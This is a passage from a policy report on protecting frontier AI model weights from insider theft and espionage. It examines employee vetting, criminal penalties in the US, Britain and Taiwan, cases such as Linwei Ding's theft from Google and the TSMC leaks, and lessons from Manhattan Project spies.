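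Pressure on employees who are exactly who they claim to be is harder to detect. Constantin reports that Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. A 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the country's intelligence work. An engineer in San Francisco might pass every test of honesty and loyalty and still give in to a threat against their parents in Shanghai.

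Herbig's data suggest that coercion is rare. It was the strongest motive for five people in the early Cold War and for nobody who began spying after 1979. Herbig attributes this to the end of Communist rule in Eastern Europe, where governments could threaten the relatives of people in the West, and to the growing acceptance of homosexuality, which made blackmail harder. But vetting may also partly explain why coercion is rare, because most of the spies in the study had clearances, and adjudicators often turn down applicants who have close family under a hostile government. AI companies employ many people whom such vetting would have excluded, so they could see more coercion than the government has.

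Excluding everyone with family in China would remove this risk, but it would also exclude a large part of the workforce. A developer could instead keep these employees from having direct access to the weights. It could also make it safe for them to report a threat, because an engineer who expects to lose a job or a visa after reporting one has a strong reason to stay silent.

### Checks without a clearance

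Gekker and colleagues describe two ways the government could help. It could extend the formal clearance system to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or run tailored background investigations that use parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance.

Formal clearances would let a company's staff read classified warnings about the spies targeting them, which is a considerable advantage. A few dozen cleared people in security and management might be enough for this. Clearing the whole research staff would subject them to the citizenship rule and the eight-month wait, without giving most researchers access to anything they needed.

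The tailored check could cover foreign citizens. It would also give employers an answer they can't buy, from agencies that may already know of an applicant. Gekker and colleagues want several levels of vetting, matched to what each person can reach, with checks repeated periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. Experts they consulted ranked this kind of vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness among possible improvements to AI security, and outside the top ten for importance. That seems about right for a measure that is fairly cheap and catches some people. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly strict rules could slow research and put off top talent.

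Such a check would be weakest for the people who cause the most concern. American investigators can interview an applicant's former neighbors in Ohio but not in Shenzhen, and Chinese authorities won't send them honest police records. For someone who grew up in China, the check might amount to a search of American intelligence files, where finding nothing would mean only that no agency had noticed the person.

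Companies would also need legal protection to act on the results. Federal law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin. It makes an exception for jobs that a statute or presidential order subjects to national security requirements, so Congress or the president would have to decide which jobs qualify.

An agency might tell a company not to trust an engineer but refuse to say why because the reason was classified. People who are denied a clearance can often appeal, according to Walsh and colleagues. The engineer would need a similar right, preferably to appeal to an official who could see the classified evidence, since a mistaken warning could end the engineer's career in the United States and lead them to work for a rival.

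## Do criminal penalties deter the theft of AI secrets?

Vetting determines who gets access to a secret, and criminal penalties are meant to deter those people from stealing it. The prison term a thief risks depends partly on whether the secret belongs to the government or to a company.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Three American laws matter most. The Espionage Act of 1917 is older than the modern classification system, and its main sections protect "national defense information," which overlaps with classified information but isn't identical to it. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 protects trade secrets, whoever owns them. The Atomic Energy Act protects restricted data about nuclear weapons and materials.

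| Law | Act | Intent | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, section 793 | Gathering national defense information, giving it to someone not entitled to it, or keeping it without permission | Usually willfulness, or reason to believe it could harm the US or help a foreign nation; gross negligence is enough for losing it | 10 years |
| Espionage Act, section 794 | Passing such information to a foreign government or its agents, or trying to | Intent or reason to believe it will be used to harm the US or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in some cases |
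| Economic Espionage Act, section 1831 | Stealing a trade secret | Intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | 15 years |
| Economic Espionage Act, section 1832 | Stealing a trade secret connected to a product or service in commerce | Intending to benefit someone other than the owner, and intending or knowing that the owner will be harmed | 10 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, communicating restricted data | Giving restricted data to anyone | Intent to harm the US or help a foreign nation | Life |
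| The same offense with a weaker intent | Giving restricted data to anyone | Reason to believe the data will be used in that way | 10 years |
| Atomic Energy Act, disclosure by insiders | A government or contractor employee, past or present, giving restricted data to an unauthorized person | Knowing that the person is unauthorized | None; a fine of up to $12,500 |

Trade-secret laws easily cover private weights. A developer that stores its weights behind access controls has probably taken the reasonable steps these laws require to keep them secret, although the defense could dispute this if the developer left copies on researchers' laptops. An appeals court freed a programmer who had copied Goldman Sachs's trading software, ruling that the law didn't cover software the bank used only internally. Congress amended the law in 2012 to cover such software, so it should also protect a model that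 a developer keeps for its own research.

Trade-secret laws can cover even military technology. A federal judge in Los Angeles sentenced the engineer Chenguang Gong to 46 months in prison for trade-secret theft after he stole designs meant to help the government detect missile launches, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Prosecutors can sometimes bring charges that don't depend on what counts as a secret. Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, faces a wiretap charge.

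Sections 793 and 1832 have the same maximum, so someone who posts weights on the internet would risk up to ten years per count whether the file was a government secret or a company's. But if the thief gives the file to a foreign state, the maximum is 15 years for a trade secret and life for national defense information.

### Could weights be national defense information?

The Supreme Court defined "national defense" broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Mihail Gorin, a Soviet agent in Los Angeles, had paid an investigator for the US Navy for reports on Japanese residents. The court upheld his conviction and held that the term covers the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness." That definition could plausibly cover a frontier model that can break into computer systems.

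*United States v. Heine* (1945) narrowed what counts as national defense information. Edmund Heine had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry from magazines, newspapers and letters to manufacturers, and sent them to Germany. A federal appeals court threw out his espionage conviction because the military had never tried to keep this information secret. Courts have since generally told jurors that information qualifies only if the government has closely held it.

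Frontier weights are closely held, but by companies rather than the government. Prosecutors could argue that this is enough when the armed forces depend on the model and officials have asked the developer to guard it. The argument would be stronger for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026, because the companies restricted access to them in consultation with the government. No court has settled the question, and prosecutors would probably add trade-secret charges rather than rely on this argument alone.

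Classification would remove most of the doubt. It would also affect prison sentences below the maximum. Federal guidelines base the recommended sentence for stealing a trade secret largely on the owner's financial loss, which is hard to estimate when the owner still has the original. For espionage, the guidelines start from a higher offense level if the information was Top Secret.

### Linwei Ding and Google

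The most important American prosecution over AI secrets so far produced a sentence of less than a year.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023 he copied 1,255 internal documents, about 14,000 pages by the government's estimate. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes how he pasted their contents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The documents covered the chips, networking equipment and software behind Google's AI supercomputers, so they were closer to algorithmic insights than to weights.

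While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai city government. The FBI arrested him in March 2024.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of seven counts of economic espionage under section 1831 and seven of trade-secret theft under section 1832. That August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew his thefts would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)).

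Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage largely because the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from the autumn of 2023, several months after he had finished uploading the documents. Ding downloaded them to his own computer that December, but prosecutors had not told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Chhabria wrote that even the later evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (order quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

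Section 1831 is broad in other ways. Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, and that the thief need not have disclosed anything. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New York agreed about sponsorship when it upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer who had sought Chinese state funding for his turbine businesses. He was sentenced to 24 months (Midpage, *United States v. Zheng*). But an engineer who steals first and looks for government money later, a natural order for someone starting a company, may fall outside the section. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted after the jury's verdict that economic espionage cases often fail because prosecutors can't prove intent.

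On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding on the seven remaining counts to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The theoretical maximum was 70 years in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. The judge had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing.

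This outcome would be hard to present to other engineers as a warning. But the prosecution also ended Ding's career in the United States and left him in uncertainty for two and a half years, which may deter people with good jobs more than the sentence does.

### British and Taiwanese penalties for stealing company secrets

Other countries have tried to give private secrets some of the legal protection of state secrets without classifying them. Under Britain's National Security Act 2023, obtaining or disclosing a trade secret carries up to 14 years in prison, compared with up to life for information that the state restricts for its own safety or interests. Both offenses require a link to a foreign power, which prosecutors can prove by showing that the defendant acted on a foreign power's behalf and ought reasonably to have known this. Section 1831, by contrast, requires actual intent or knowledge.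 The British law might still not have covered Ding, who seems to have been working mainly for himself.

Taiwan went further in 2022, when its legislature created a category of "national core key technologies," meaning those whose loss to foreign entities would significantly damage the island's security, industrial competitiveness or economy. The cabinet's list started with 22 technologies in December 2023, including chipmaking at 14 nanometers and below, and had grown to 42 by February 2026, according to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026). Stealing trade secrets about these technologies for China or another foreign power carries 5 to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million, about $3 million (TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022)). A separate offense covers taking such secrets for use abroad, even if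 no government is involved.

Taiwanese prosecutors used that second offense in a case over secrets taken from TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese firm that sells chipmaking equipment to TSMC. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometer process, then its most advanced. They let him photograph or copy the material, which Tokyo Electron could use to improve its equipment and win more orders.

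TSMC noticed irregularities and reported them in July 2025. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to 10 years and three TSMC engineers to between two and six years each, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). The court also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese branch NT$150 million for failing to supervise Chen, which the company can avoid by paying the same total to TSMC and the treasury. Taiwan's Supreme Court made the two longest sentences final that July.

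Chen worked for a commercial supplier from a friendly country, yet his sentence was about ten times as long as Ding's. The thefts were different, but the laws explain part of the gap, because Taiwanese prosecutors did not have to prove that Chen intended or knew that his theft would help a foreign government. TSMC did not have to change its factories, staff or ownership, and nobody needed a security clearance. A similar American law for model weights would be much easier to pass and administer than classification, although each company would still be responsible for its own security.

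The penalties did not deter Chen, however, who committed most of his thefts after Taiwan had published its list. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted four more former TSMC employees, this time on charges of stealing technology to take to China (Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). These cases don't show whether the law deters other engineers, because those who decide not to steal are never prosecuted.

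### Certainty matters more than severity

Criminologists have better evidence on ordinary crime. Daniel Nagin of Carnegie Mellon University reviewed it in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the chance of being caught deters people much more than the length of the punishment. Visible police patrols in high-crime areas tend to reduce crime, while lengthening already long sentences has little effect. In one of the studies he discussed, the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that the rate of offending among young offenders in Florida barely fell when they turned 18, even though they then faced much longer sentences.

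One reason may be that people give little weight to the distant future. Suppose someone cares 10 percent less about each year in prison than about the year before. A 20-year sentence then feels about as bad as 8.8 years would if every year counted fully, and a 40-year sentence feels like 9.9. Doubling the sentence therefore makes the threat only about 12 percent worse, while doubling the chance of being caught makes it twice as bad.

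Nobody has done comparable research on spies, because there are too few known cases and nobody can count the unknown ones. Spies are usually adults with careers and families, and they often plan for months, so a long sentence could deter them more than it deters teenage burglars. But the CIA still found volunteers in Moscow even though the Soviet Union shot people it caught spying for the West. One of them, the engineer Adolf Tolkachev, had to approach the agency several times before it accepted him.

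There is also direct evidence that spies pay attention to their risk of capture. Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's case files for his name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. An engineer who read about Hanssen, Ames and Montes might notice their prison sentences of life or 25 years, but also how many years each of them spied before being caught.

Nagin's finding therefore probably applies to insiders who steal for money or status and hope to get away with it. If so, a developer can do more to deter them than Congress can. Google's activity logs didn't stop Ding, as FDD points out, but investigators got their evidence against him from them. A system that had raised an alarm in his first week would have been a better deterrent if the staff had known about it. Raising the maximum sentence from 10 years to life would do little to deter theft at a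 company that can't tell who copied the file.

### Thieves the law can't reach

A hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service from their own country can usually ignore American law. American prosecutors have charged many Chinese and Russian officers who have never appeared in an American court.

The case of the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, shows how hard it is to punish a foreign buyer. Prosecutors said that it paid Walter Liew, an engineer in California, for stolen DuPont methods of making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Prosecutors could arrest Liew, and in 2014 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Justice Department had charged Pangang in 2012, but the company argued for years that prosecutors had not properly served it with a summons and that it had immunity as an arm of the Chinese state. It lost both arguments. The trial opened on July 7, 2026,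 and six days later the department dropped the case without explanation, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

Sanctions can reach some of these people. Under a law signed in January 2023, the US government can penalize foreigners who commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the government first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker of software flaws and his companies. In October it sanctioned Ding's start-up, a Beijing investment firm called MiraclePlus and three of its funds. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)). That could worry investors who need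 American money or partners, but it would hardly affect the Ministry of State Security.

Intelligence services also try to protect the people who work for them. They can arrange an escape, as the KGB did for some of its British agents, or secure a prisoner's release through an exchange. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. Belgium arrested him in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He went home in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. A recruiter can cite his case to a recruit inside an AI company, although the recruit can't count on similar treatment.

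Some leakers are willing to go to prison. Daniel Ellsberg expected to spend the rest of his life there when he gave the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, to the press in 1971. Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, told an online contact that prison or even execution frightened her less than the publicity. An AI employee who believes that powerful models should belong to everyone could be just as willing. This is a serious gap in deterrence for weights, because one such person could put the file on the internet in an afternoon if the technical controls allowed it.

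### When a trial exposes the secret

To convict someone of stealing a secret, prosecutors usually have to tell a judge and jury something about it. The defendant can threaten to reveal more unless the government drops the charges, a tactic known as graymail. Sometimes the government decides not to prosecute at all. It never charged the atomic spy Theodore Hall, partly because a trial would have revealed that American codebreakers were reading Soviet cables.

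Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to limit the problem. Before trial, the defense must give notice of any classified information it expects to disclose. The judge then decides in a closed hearing what is relevant and admissible. Prosecutors can offer a summary or an agreed statement of facts in place of admissible material. The judge must accept the substitute if the defendant can mount as good a defense with it as with the original. If the judge rejects the substitute and the attorney general still refuses to release the secret, the judge can dismiss the affected charges.

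The case of Wen Ho Lee tested that choice. Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, came under suspicion in the late 1990s during an investigation into whether China had stolen the design of an American warhead. The FBI found no proof that he had spied, but it found that he had copied large amounts of nuclear weapons code from the laboratory's secure network to an unsecured one and to portable tapes. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act, some of which carried life in prison.

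Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, while the case against him weakened. An FBI agent admitted giving incorrect testimony about him. A former weapons designer testified that nearly all of the information was already public. The judge, James Parker, also ruled that much of the classified material was relevant to the defense, which meant the government might have to discuss weapons code in open court. In September 2000 the government dropped 58 counts. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defense information, and Parker released him with an apology for his treatment.

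A case about stolen weights should be easier to try than one about stolen algorithmic insights. Prosecutors could identify the file by its size and its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, without showing the jury any weights. With algorithmic insights, jurors may have to see the secrets themselves. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents he copied did not qualify as trade secrets (Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026)), and jurors can't judge that without learning what is in them. The Economic Espionage Act lets courts seal such evidence. For a state, the most sensitive part of the case might be how it caught the thief, especially if it relied on an informant in Beijing.

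### What courts have actually imposed

Prison terms vary far more than the statutes suggest.

| Offender | Secrets | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | Identities of Soviet officers spying for the US, sold to Moscow | Life |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI counterintelligence secrets, sold to Moscow | Life |
| Ana Montes | Intelligence on Cuba, given to Havana | 25 years |
| Chelsea Manning | Military reports and diplomatic cables, leaked | 35 years, of which she served about seven |
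| Reality Winner | One NSA report, leaked | 5 years 3 months |
| Harold Martin | NSA files, kept at home | 9 years |
| Joshua Schulte | CIA hacking tools, leaked | 40 years, including time for child sexual abuse images |
| Jack Teixeira | Military intelligence documents, posted online | 15 years |
| Walter Liew | DuPont pigment technology, sold to Chinese firms | 15 years |
| Chen Li-ming | TSMC chipmaking technology (Taiwan) | 10 years |
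| Chenguang Gong | Missile-detection technology | 3 years 10 months |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | General Electric turbine technology | 2 years |
| Linwei Ding | Google AI infrastructure | 1 year minus a day |

Winner, an NSA contractor, leaked a single document to a news site and received a sentence more than five times as long as Ding's, though Ding took about 14,000 pages. Judging by these cases, classifying model weights would probably lengthen the sentence of anyone caught stealing them. But the table also leaves out Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a vast collection of NSA documents in 2013. He has lived in Russia ever since and has never been tried.

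### Other uses for a long sentence

Defenders of harsh penalties can reasonably argue that a long sentence is useful even if it deters nobody, because prosecutors can offer to reduce it in exchange for cooperation. Hanssen avoided the death penalty by pleading guilty and agreeing to tell investigators what he had given Moscow. Ames cooperated partly to win a lighter sentence for his wife, who had helped him. Even Lee's plea bargain required him to explain under oath what had happened to the tapes.

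A developer whose weights had been stolen would badly want the thief's cooperation, because the thief could explain how the file got out, who received it and whether anyone else at the company was involved. Prosecutors can offer less leniency in exchange for that cooperation when the likely sentence is a year.

Prison also makes it harder for offenders to pass on more secrets. This doesn't help once the weights have been stolen, because others can still use the copy while the thief is in prison. It matters more for someone who knows algorithmic insights, since a few years away from the field would make most of that knowledge obsolete. But prisoners can still reach foreign governments. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia, used his son to contact the Russians again from federal prison and collect more money for his past work.

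## How did the atomic bomb project lose its secrets?

The Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help, had guarded sites, compartmentalized information, censors and its own counterintelligence agents. Spies risked the death penalty, but several people still spied on the project, and the Soviet Union obtained the design of the plutonium bomb before the Americans first tested it in July 1945.

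### Fences, censors and one open laboratory

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, put its main sites where few outsiders would see them. Workers enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, where about 1,200 residents had to leave their homes, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*. Scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos, on an isolated mesa in New Mexico. Censors there read the staff's letters, and security officers questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about coded puzzles he sent his wife. The government also asked newspapers and radio stations not to mention atomic energy.

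Compartmentation probably protected more than the fences did. About 200,000 people took part in the three countries, and many never knew they were working on a bomb. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that only a few hundred could have given Moscow sweeping information of vital importance.

The army's Counter Intelligence Corps had assigned its first agents to the project by February 1943, according to Tagg's *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (2016). The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) quotes an official history's count of more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. During the war, the agents identified none of the five spies described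 below.

Los Alamos was less compartmentalized than the rest of the project. Groves at first wanted a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, but its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on free discussion inside the fence, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Groves gave way, and the scientific staff met every week to hear about one another's problems. This openness probably helped the laboratory adapt faster in the summer of 1944, when it found that plutonium made in reactors would detonate too early in the gun-type bomb it had planned. It had to reorganize around implosion, a much harder design in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union, joined the laboratory that August.

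### Five spies

| Spy | Job | What he passed | Authorities identified him | Public learned of him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist, New York and Los Alamos | Uranium enrichment by gaseous diffusion; the plutonium bomb | 1949 | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | The principle of implosion; methods of separating uranium | 1950 | 1995 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | Sketches of the molds for the bomb's explosive lenses | 1950 | 1950 |
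| George Koval | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Dayton, Ohio | Production of polonium, used in the bomb's trigger | 1950s | 2007 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Uncertain | 1955 | 2019 |

Other spies worked outside these sites. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, gave a Soviet officer uranium samples and was arrested in 1946 after a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa defected.

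The US Army posted three of the five to the project. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League at 16 but was still allowed to work at Los Alamos. Compartmentation kept him from knowing what the molds he made there were for, until his wife told him that he was working on an atomic bomb. She had heard it from members of the Soviet spy network who wanted to recruit him.

Greenglass could give away only limited information. When a Soviet official asked him for a formula describing the explosive lenses, he couldn't supply it because he was not a scientist. The Joint Committee ranked him the least damaging of the spies it knew about. He was arrested in June 1950 after his courier, Harry Gold, confessed.

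Koval was a trained Soviet agent. Born in Iowa, he moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, and Soviet military intelligence sent him back in 1940. The army drafted him, noticed his scientific education and made him a radiation technician, which let him move around the plants. The army's checks evidently missed his eight years abroad or failed to follow them up. He returned to the Soviet Union in 1948, and most Americans first heard of him when President Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award in 2007.

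Seborer's case took even longer to come out. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reconstructs it from FBI files and notes on the KGB's archives. Seborer came from a family with many communist connections, and the army sent him to Oak Ridge and then to Los Alamos because he had studied engineering. After the war a navy laboratory tried to remove him as a security risk, but a review board overruled it. Investigators had found his communist associations but no hint of espionage. He left the country in 1951. Four years later an informant inside the American Communist Party gave the FBI its first solid lead, which the bureau could not pursue openly without endangering the informant.

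Nobody knows how much Seborer passed. A lawyer who had worked with him said he handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb," while a 1947 KGB message described his group as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes point out that the group may have worked for Soviet military intelligence before the KGB took it over, and that Moscow gave Seborer a medal in 1964.

Until 1995 the public knew of only two spies at Los Alamos. It now knows of four, and the fourth was identified more than 70 years after the spying. Any count of known spies is therefore a minimum, even at organizations that believe they have had none.

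### A British assurance

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer*, Fuchs did by far the most damage. He had been a Communist activist in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933, after the Nazis took power. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls, another refugee, recruited him for the British bomb project. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had doubts about Fuchs, but Peierls vouched for him and he received a clearance. The British government also knew that Gestapo reports named Fuchs as a Communist, but it could not check them, and the Gestapo was not a neutral source.

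In 1943 the American and British governments agreed to build the bomb as partners, and Britain sent Fuchs to New York with a team of scientists. The British certified that he could be trusted. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the Americans accepted this "without further inquiry," because Britain was a sovereign nation and they thought it improper to ask how it had reached its decision. Fuchs met a Soviet courier in America, although one MI5 officer had reasoned that he would be less of a security risk there because he would find it hard to contact communists.

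A full American investigation might have failed too, since Fuchs had spent most of his life in Germany, by then an enemy country. But the most useful warning was already in British files, and the Americans never asked to see them. They trusted Britain again in November 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the project, cleared Fuchs for another visit 16 days after the British requested it.

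By then MI5 had investigated him once. After the war Fuchs worked at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory, where the security officer reported concerns about him in 1946. MI5 watched him for several months the following year but found nothing, because he had temporarily broken off contact with the Soviets. In 1949 decoded Soviet cables pointed to a spy in the British team. Fuchs confessed after several interviews. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an MI5 investigator repeatedly led him to believe during these interviews that he could keep his job. In March 1950 he was sentenced to 14 years in prison.

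Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest physicist at Los Alamos. In October 1944, while visiting New York, he offered his help to the Soviets because he thought it dangerous for one country alone to have the bomb. The decoded cables exposed him as well, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him. Without a confession, prosecutors would have needed the cables, which the government would not use in court, so Hall was never charged. He moved to Britain, became a biologist and died in 1999.

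### Why the system missed them

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's view that the project's security had three goals: to keep out the Axis powers, to keep out allies such as the Soviet Union, and to keep American politicians, the public and most of the project's own scientists from learning the whole story. It achieved the first and third. Groves worried that Congress would discover the project's enormous budget and cut it off. He later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions rather than finding disloyal people.

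The FBI, which knew the most about American communists, was not responsible for vetting the project's staff until 1947. The project also had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly, and many of the best physicists were refugees, left-wing or both.

These circumstances make the Manhattan Project weaker evidence against modern clearances than it first appears. Fuchs was never investigated as thoroughly as an American applicant for a Top Secret clearance is today, and the Soviet Union was then an ally with admirers in many Western universities. The pressure to put speed ahead of vetting seems more likely to recur. A government that took over frontier AI during a race with China would have to choose between vetting thousands of researchers properly and letting them work without delay.

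### How much time did the Soviet Union save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the American test. In September 1948, the CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The bomb was essentially a copy of the American plutonium design, which Soviet scientists used because they were under pressure to finish quickly and knew it worked.

| Estimate | Time saved by spying | Main reason |
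|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months | The Soviets could avoid American mistakes and false leads |
| David Holloway, 1994 | Two to three years | Soviet physicists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without help |
| Michael Gordin, 2009 | Possibly none | The Soviets had to check everything the spies sent |

The Joint Committee asked how much faster the United States would have progressed if it had known at the start of the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. One of its examples was that the Americans had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different method, and Fuchs knew the details of gaseous diffusion, the method that proved best. This comparison is a reasonable way to estimate how much work a spy can save, but the Soviet Union faced different obstacles, so the saved work did not necessarily give it a bomb sooner.

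Holloway, a Stanford historian who interviewed many of the Soviet scientists, stresses how capable they were. Two of them calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he said the Soviet scientists could have continued without intelligence, though more slowly. But Fuchs told them that plutonium would go off too early in a simple bomb, which they could not have measured because they had no plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wrote that espionage let them "bypass many very labor-intensive phases," according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

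Gordin, a historian at Princeton, doubts that the spies saved the Soviets any time, but he accepts that they greatly reduced the Soviets' uncertainty. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, feared that the intelligence was a trap. Kurchatov could show it to very few colleagues, and the bomb's designers had to verify Fuchs's description themselves. A second source, Hall, helped confirm it. But checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, so the spies probably saved at least some scientific work.

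Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that shortages of uranium and heavy industry slowed the Soviets more than physics did, and that a trust run by Groves controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, many of them looking for uranium or mining it. Soviet scientists who searched defeated Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Kurchatov estimated that this alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

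Kurchatov had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by June 1945, but the reactor that would make the plutonium did not start until June 1948, so his designers had three years in which they might have solved much of the problem without Fuchs. Fuchs's information on gaseous diffusion did not produce quick results either, since the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The spies probably saved more time by showing which routes were worth trying than by supplying the final design. The US government also helped the Soviets choose routes by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, days after Hiroshima. Soviet engineers used it as a guide.

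Espionage seems most likely to have saved the Soviet bomb project one to two years, though the evidence does not rule out Holloway's higher figure or Gordin's zero. Even a short gain might have mattered, because Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that having the bomb made him more willing to do so. Historians disagree about how much it influenced him.

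### What the secrecy did protect

Germany and Japan never obtained the bomb's design, and Hiroshima took both countries' scientists by surprise. The British had interned ten leading German scientists in a bugged country house. When they heard the news on the BBC, Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist among them, at first refused to believe the weapon was an atomic bomb.

It is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to this. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that it knew nothing about the American one. German officials had decided in 1942, for their own reasons, not to attempt a full-scale project. Germany was also much worse placed than the Soviet Union to recruit physicists who had fled Hitler.

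The secrecy worked at home. In 1943 the secretary of war persuaded Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military waste, to stop asking about the Hanford plant. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

The United States kept some secrets even from the Soviets. Holloway has seen no document showing that Stalin knew about the plan to bomb Japan, although spies had told Moscow that a test was coming. After Hiroshima, Stalin attacked Japanese forces two days earlier than planned because he feared the war would end before he could join it.

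### A bomb design and a file of weights

Someone who stole the bomb's design still needed uranium, reactors and a large workforce. The need for materials gave the United States a second defense, although the stolen plutonium design weakened it by helping the Soviets make good use of their poor ore. A thief with a model's weights needs chips and competent engineers, and could have the model running within weeks. Export controls on chips are the nearest equivalent to Groves's uranium monopoly, but they are a weaker barrier because running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

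A stolen model is also easier to check than a stolen bomb design. Kurchatov's team could not be sure that the plutonium design worked until they had spent four years building a bomb, whereas engineers can test a stolen model's abilities in an afternoon, though finding a flaw planted by the developer would take longer. Stolen information about unfinished research is less dependable than a finished design or model. Fuchs, for example, also told the Soviets about early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which turned out not to work.

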